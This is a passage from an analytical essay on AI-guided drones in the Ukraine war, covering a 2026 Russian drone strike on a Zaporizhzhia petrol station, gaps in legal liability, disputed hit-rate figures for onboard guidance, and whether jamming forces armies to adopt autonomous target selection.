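### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more physical evidence for the petrol station strike of 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that the drone was a Molniya with software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone flew with about five others and none of them sent radio signals. The investigators also read unencrypted computer modules that held pictures of the terrain and code listing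 the kinds of object to attack.

Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. The findings also come from one side in the war. But the missing antennas, the radio silence and the recovered code support each other, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its own.

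The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. That description can mislead, because the software did not select the victims. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, as a missile on a fixed route could also have done.

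A pilot with live video might have steered the drone round the building or called off the attack. But people had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and a working link would not have made that decision lawful. An investigator therefore has to examine the decisions to attack the station and to send a drone that nobody could redirect, as well as the software's selection of the tank.

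In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) uses the case to argue that existing law leaves a gap in liability. Once a drone is out of contact, only what people did before launch can make them liable, and international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. The operators chose a category of target, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that they intended these deaths. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty with enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build autonomous weapons.

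The opposing view is that whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for the precautions taken. This principle works fairly well when the loss of contact was foreseeable. A commander who sends out a drone with no radio has chosen its lost-link behaviour, and a court can judge that choice. The principle works less well when jamming is unexpected or the software does something its testers never saw. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that nobody can verify what a drone detected during a jammed mission. Investigators can sometimes recover part of that information, as they did from the modules in Zaporizhzhia, but those investigators were on the side that was attacked.

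### How much onboard guidance improves hit rates

The most widely quoted figures come from Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It estimates that onboard guidance raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would reduce the average number of drones used per successful strike from nearly seven to between one and two.

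How much guidance improves the hit rate depends on the starting rate. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units hit their targets 30–50% of the time, with rates as low as 10% for new pilots. A rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times the rate for most units, less than the three to four times that CSIS reports. Rates without guidance may have fallen since as jamming spread. Euromaidan Press (2025) quotes a source who said that the share of drones reaching their targets was constantly decreasing.

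None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, in which similar pilots attack similar targets with and without the software. Guided drones were rare when CSIS published its estimate. Breaking Defense (2025) put them at about 10,000, or 0.5% of Ukraine's purchases, and units may have saved them for favourable targets or for unusually hard ones. Crews often can't confirm a hit, because the jamming that cuts the control link can also cut the video. In the CSIS estimate, success meant striking within a reasonable radius, not at an exact point.

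Still, a gain this large is unlikely to be due to selection effects alone, and it fits the reports from pilots such as Mex. The gain is in how often a drone reaches a target that a person has already picked. The Institute for the Study of War noted in June 2025 that drones with this kind of vision could home in on a target after losing contact but still relied on people to distinguish one target from another. There are no comparable figures for how often drones that select their own targets select lawful ones.

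### Whether jamming makes autonomy unavoidable

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that an army facing heavy jamming has little choice but to use them. If remote control fails near every worthwhile target, drones that need a human operator will miss, and the side that insists on human control will lose more soldiers. Removing the radio, as in the later V2Us, also leaves an enemy nothing to jam.

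One response to jamming is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Russia introduced such drones in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press, before either side had much autonomy to rely on. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps the video feed and can call off the attack until the last moment. But the cable's weight limits how much explosive the drone can carry and shortens its flight. The cable can replace autonomy for many attacks near the front, but hardly for a strike hundreds of kilometres away.

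Narrower orders can cover much of what cables can't. Jamming is a reason to let a drone steer without its pilot, but not necessarily to let it choose what to attack. If the pilot can see the target before the link fails, the third choice gives the army the higher hit rate, and a person still selects the target. CSIS reports that the software can recognise targets from about a kilometre away in combat and up to two kilometres in good conditions, which is often outside the worst of the jamming. People can select a distant fuel depot or bridge before launch because it won't move.

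Ukraine's practice supports this reply. Its forces face some of the heaviest jamming in the world, yet its defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. An officer quoted by Главком said his unit always keeps an operator involved. Ukraine has put guidance software on thousands of drones, but its only known uses of drones that select their own targets are the test near Bakhmut and strikes in occupied Crimea. A former defence minister, who described the Crimea strikes in July 2026, said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone used in them.

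Ukraine's restraint may not last. Kokhanovskyy says that officials are discussing looser rules with drone companies. The restraint may also have been partly technical, since The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reported in 2025 that developers were running into the limits of their hardware. If so, Ukraine's example shows that an army can fight under jamming without autonomous target selection, but not that it would still refuse the technology if it worked well.

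Narrower orders don't help with a mobile target that nobody can see before contact ends, such as a missile launcher that moves every hour deep behind the front. The remaining option is not to attack. The law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a commander who can't verify it, either in person or through a weapon that can do so reliably, must not attack. An enemy could then protect a launcher by jamming the area around it, and might go on killing people with it. The commander may also turn to artillery, which could do more harm to civilians than a drone that at least searches for a launcher.

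Those drawbacks are serious, but they depend on where the weapon is used. In an empty desert, a search limited to one valley, one type of launcher and twenty minutes might be safer than shelling, but it probably wouldn't be on a road that families use to flee. The Pentagon faced a similar choice with LOCAAS, a weapon designed to search for mobile launchers, and cancelled the program.
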